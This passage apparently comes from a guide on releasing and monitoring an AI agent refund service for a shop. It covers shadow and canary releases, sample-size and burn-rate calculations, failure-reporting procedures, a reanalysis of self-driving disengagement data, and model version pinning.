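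Challenge can become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search for objections can suffer from the same confirmation bias and depend heavily on the reviewer's expertise. Hawkins illustrates his method with one simplified example and leaves its validation on larger systems to future work. Requiring independent challenge is sensible, but there is little evidence on how much bias it removes. The shop can at least choose a reviewer who gains nothing from an early release and has the authority to delay it.

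Numerical thresholds can make the release decision harder to sway. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production. They also warn that teams can game such scores and that a good score shouldn't be enough for release. If the refund team adjusts its prompts until the service passes one test set, it will need to test the service on new requests to find out whether it has really improved.

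### Shadow running, canary release and full release

The shop can introduce a new version in three stages, each putting more customers at risk and revealing more about how the version behaves.

| Stage | How it works | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow running | The new version receives copies of live requests, but only the old version's decisions take effect | Payment faults, and customers' reactions to the new version |
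| Canary release | The new version serves a small share of customers, and the old one serves the rest | Small increases in failures, and problems that appear only at full load |
| Full release | The new version serves everyone | Silent failures that nobody audits |

During shadow running, the harness has to block every action with an outside effect, including emails to customers and notes in shared memory. Shadow running also can't show how some conversations would have continued. For example, if the new version would have asked for a photograph and the old one didn't, nobody knows what the customer would have sent.

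Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that even a fully automated release process can't find every defect before the service receives real traffic. A canary release therefore sends part of that traffic to the new version, the canary, and uses the old version as a control. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's automated system for comparing the two, which tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. If both versions read the same faulty order database, they may look equally good even though both overpay.

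The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Google Cloud. This estimate may not apply to AI agents, whose wrong answers often trigger no alert.

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version so that nobody gets two different answers about the same coat. It also has to keep the old version ready to restore and, after restoring it, remove any bad notes the new version left in memory.

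### Why a small canary can miss a doubled failure rate

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 2%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, if the versions are equally good. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the number of requests in each group, or arm:

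n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

With 1,000 requests a day split equally, the shop would need almost five days and would expose half of its customers to the new version. A 5% canary gets only 50 requests a day. It needs about 1,600 requests instead of 2,300 because its control group is so large, but collecting them takes 32 days.

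If the shop stopped after three days, the canary would have served 150 requests, and a 2% failure rate would produce three failures on average. A version that still failed on 1% of requests would produce three or more failures about 19% of the time, so the shop could conclude little from the result.

A short canary is useful for finding severe faults. If the new version failed on 10% of requests, about 100 requests in each arm would be enough to show it, and the 5% canary would reach that in two days. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* also describes the purpose as finding obvious harm, such as a fivefold increase in crashes.

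All these calculations depend on counting every failure. A program can count error messages, but a person has to check for most of the silent failures. At six minutes each, checking 4,600 requests would take 460 hours.

Shadow running greatly reduces the reviewing needed because both versions handle the same requests. Where they reach the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between their failure rates. If they disagree on 4% of 2,300 requests, reviewers need to check only 92, which takes about nine hours. The shop needs only about 800 requests if the new version makes all of the old version's mistakes and adds its own, but the full 2,300 if their mistakes are unrelated. Checking only disagreements measures the difference between the versions' failure rates, not the rates themselves, so the shop still needs a random audit to show that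 the new version meets the 1% limit.

### What to monitor after release

Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring an AI system's inputs and its actions as well as its results. For the refund service, five kinds of signal are useful:

- Latency and errors show that a component is slow or down. They also show whether the service stays within its limits on visible failures, but they don't reveal wrong answers.
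- Drift is a change in the requests the service receives. The shop can count sale orders and gift-card orders each day, and compare the wording of new requests with that of the requests in its tests. Drift is a reason to retest, but some drift is harmless.
- Tool-call patterns can reveal a problem even when each call is allowed. A records agent that normally opens one order for each request might suddenly open 40. Such a change may come from a loop, a new model version or an attack.
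- Overrides are cases in which a reviewer rejects what an agent proposed. A fall in overrides can mean that the agents have improved or that tired reviewers have stopped reading. Planting a few cases with known errors helps to tell these apart.
- Audits of randomly chosen requests are the main defence against silent failures, since every request has the same chance of selection whether or not anything looked wrong.

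Audits are slow to detect small changes. If the shop checks 100 requests a day and knows that its normal failure rate is 1%, it needs about 980 checks, or ten days, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. By then the service will have produced about 100 extra wrong outcomes. The audit also takes ten hours of work a day. The shop could add checks of large refunds, but it should report those separately, because including them would distort its estimate of the overall failure rate.

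The shop needs detailed records to trace a change to its cause. The tracing tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues records the provider, model name and request number for each model call, and the tool and call number for each tool call. The shop should add the versions of its prompts and refund rules to these records. It can then check whether the failures began with a particular change.

Some actions are so harmful that an audit afterwards would be too late. Pan and colleagues want an independent program to check such actions before they take effect, and the agent must not be able to disable it. The program's response should increase with the risk, from extra logging, to a pause or a request for human confirmation, to isolating the system. They suggest judging these controls by how many serious actions they miss, how many false alarms they raise, and how quickly they contain a problem.

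### An alarm for the error budget

An alarm that rings after every failed request would soon be ignored, while an alarm that rings only after the monthly error budget has run out would be useless. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* solves this by measuring how fast a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the whole period. Google suggests alerting an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so the burn rate is

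0.02 × 720 = 14.4

The alarm should ring when the service is failing at 14.4 times the permitted rate, which would use up its error budget in 50 hours. The refund service is allowed to fail visibly on 0.5% of requests, so its alarm should ring when 7.2% of an hour's requests fail, or about three failures at the average of 42 requests an hour.

Google adds slower alarms for smaller problems. One sends an immediate alert when a system uses 5% of its error budget in six hours, a burn rate of 6. Another opens a ticket for someone to handle in working hours when the system uses 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1. The one-hour alarm also requires a burn rate above 14.4 over the last five minutes, so that it stops soon after the problem does.

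These rules suit busy services better than the refund shop. In an hour with only ten requests, one failure is a 10% failure rate, 20 times the permitted rate, and would wake an engineer. The extra condition hardly helps, because five minutes of average traffic contain only three or four requests. The shop could require at least three failures before the alarm rings. It could also send artificial requests through the service, but Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real customers.

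The same alarm doesn't work for every limit in the shop's specification. The service may hand off 15% of requests, or 4,500 a month. At average traffic, handing off every request for an hour would use only 0.9% of that allowance, so a 2% alarm would never go off. Google gives a similar example for a service with a 90% availability target. For handoffs, the shop should instead set an alarm on the number of cases waiting for reviewers.

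The monthly allowance for wrong payments is 30, and 2% of that is less than one payment, so the shop should investigate every wrong payment it finds.

### From a failure to a repair

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is a procedure for making sure that a reported failure leads to a repair that works. Suppose the nightly comparison with the card processor finds that a customer received two refunds of €30 for one €60 coat:

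1. Report: the shop records the failure with its severity, the versions in use and the number of requests the service has handled.
2. Analysis: the trace shows that the customer wrote again and got a second case, the known gap in the ledger's protection.
3. Corrective action: before opening a case, the harness now searches for earlier cases about the same item.
4. Verification: the team replays the original requests, tests other repeated requests, and compares the rate of duplicates before and after the change.

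The team then adds the case to its regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it runs after every change. Because the repair also changes the system, some of the old evidence no longer applies. For example, the new search might wrongly merge separate claims for two identical coats.

If repairs work, the failure rate should fall over time, which engineers call reliability growth. To measure it, they need to know both how many times the system failed and how much it was used, which is its exposure. For a refund service, exposure could be the number of requests or tool calls. Pan and colleagues note that public collections of AI incidents usually don't record exposure, so these collections can help classify causes but can't provide failure rates.

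### Reliability growth in self-driving cars

Pan and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis of self-driving tests in California shows how to do the calculation. It uses the 2017–2019 disengagement records mentioned earlier, which contain 479 exits from autonomous mode by four companies' cars. These records are too old to be used to judge the companies' current cars. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) modelled such events with an adjustment for mileage, whereas Pan and colleagues added up the events and miles for each company in each month.

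If a company drove x miles in month t, their model expects this number of disengagements:

x × exp(α + βt)

α sets the company's initial rate per mile, and β determines how that rate changes each month. A negative β means reliability growth. The mileage, x, is the exposure.

The estimate of β also needs a margin of error. The standard Poisson model assumes that the monthly counts vary around their expected values by a certain amount, with a variance equal to the mean. Real counts often vary more, which statisticians call overdispersion. This can happen if a software problem causes several disengagements in one month, or if a company changes its routes. Pan and colleagues estimated the extra variation with

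φ = Σ[(observed − expected)² / expected] / degrees of freedom

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters. A φ of about 1 fits the Poisson model. For larger values, they multiplied the standard error of β by √φ.

| Company | Disengagements | φ | β | Adjusted standard error | Estimated monthly change in rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
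| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

With an unadjusted standard error of 0.011, Waymo's trend looked weakly downward. After the adjustment, the 95% interval for its monthly change runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 1%, so the trend is indistinguishable from zero. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI remain clear. Pan and colleagues conclude that the Waymo data justify continued monitoring but not a claim of progress.

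Waymo may still have improved. It already had the lowest rate of the four companies, and the data are compatible with a substantial fall over the two years. Zoox's estimate is also uncertain because the company drove relatively few miles.

The model also ignores differences between individual cars, and the adjustment widens the margin of error without explaining why the counts vary. A falling rate could come from easier routes or from drivers who take over less readily. The analysis excludes collisions, which are rarer and more severe and would need their own model.

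The refund shop faces the same problem when it checks a repair. Suppose visible failures fall from 120 one month to 90 the next, with 30,000 requests each month. If the counts followed the Poisson model, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. With a φ of 2, which is plausible if a few outages cause most of the failures, it would do so about 14% of the time. The shop should then collect another month or two of data before it concludes that the repair worked.

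### When the supplier changes the model

Even when the shop changes nothing, its model provider can change the model without the shop's knowledge. The main protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. For each call, the shop should log both the version it requested and the version the provider reports.

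Pinning only postpones updates, because providers eventually retire old versions. An old version may also keep a weakness that attackers have learned to exploit. The shop should therefore test a replacement while the old version is still available and, like any other release, introduce it through shadow running and a canary.

A regression suite can detect changes that nobody announced. The shop could run the same 300 requests every day, including past failures and some rare requests. An update that broke 5% of them would cause about 15 new failures. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% would add only three, which could be chance, so the suite doesn't replace the random audit. If the results change while the requests, prompts and tools stay the same, the model endpoint is the likely cause.

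The shop could also ask for a contract that guarantees 90 days' notice before the provider retires a version, a period in which both versions are available, and prompt notice of faults that affect the quality of answers. A small customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms, though. Notice gives the shop time to test the new version, which may still be unsuitable for refunds.

Even if the shop pins the model's version and has a good contract, the provider can still change its hardware, the way it groups requests, its content filters or the software that chooses tokens. The faults that Anthropic reported in 2025 came from routing and software errors that made answers worse, so pinning the model's version would not have prevented them. The shop could control these layers by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would then have to maintain those layers and find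 their faults.

When the shop suspects an unannounced change, part of its reliability case no longer holds. Hawkins recommends considering temporary restrictions, or a complete stop, while the team reassesses the case. The refund service makes about 600 payments a day, but its reviewers can handle only 150 cases, so they can't approve every payment. The shop could keep paying small refunds automatically, with the receipt check still in place, and queue the rest until the regression suite and a fresh audit show whether the old evidence still applies.
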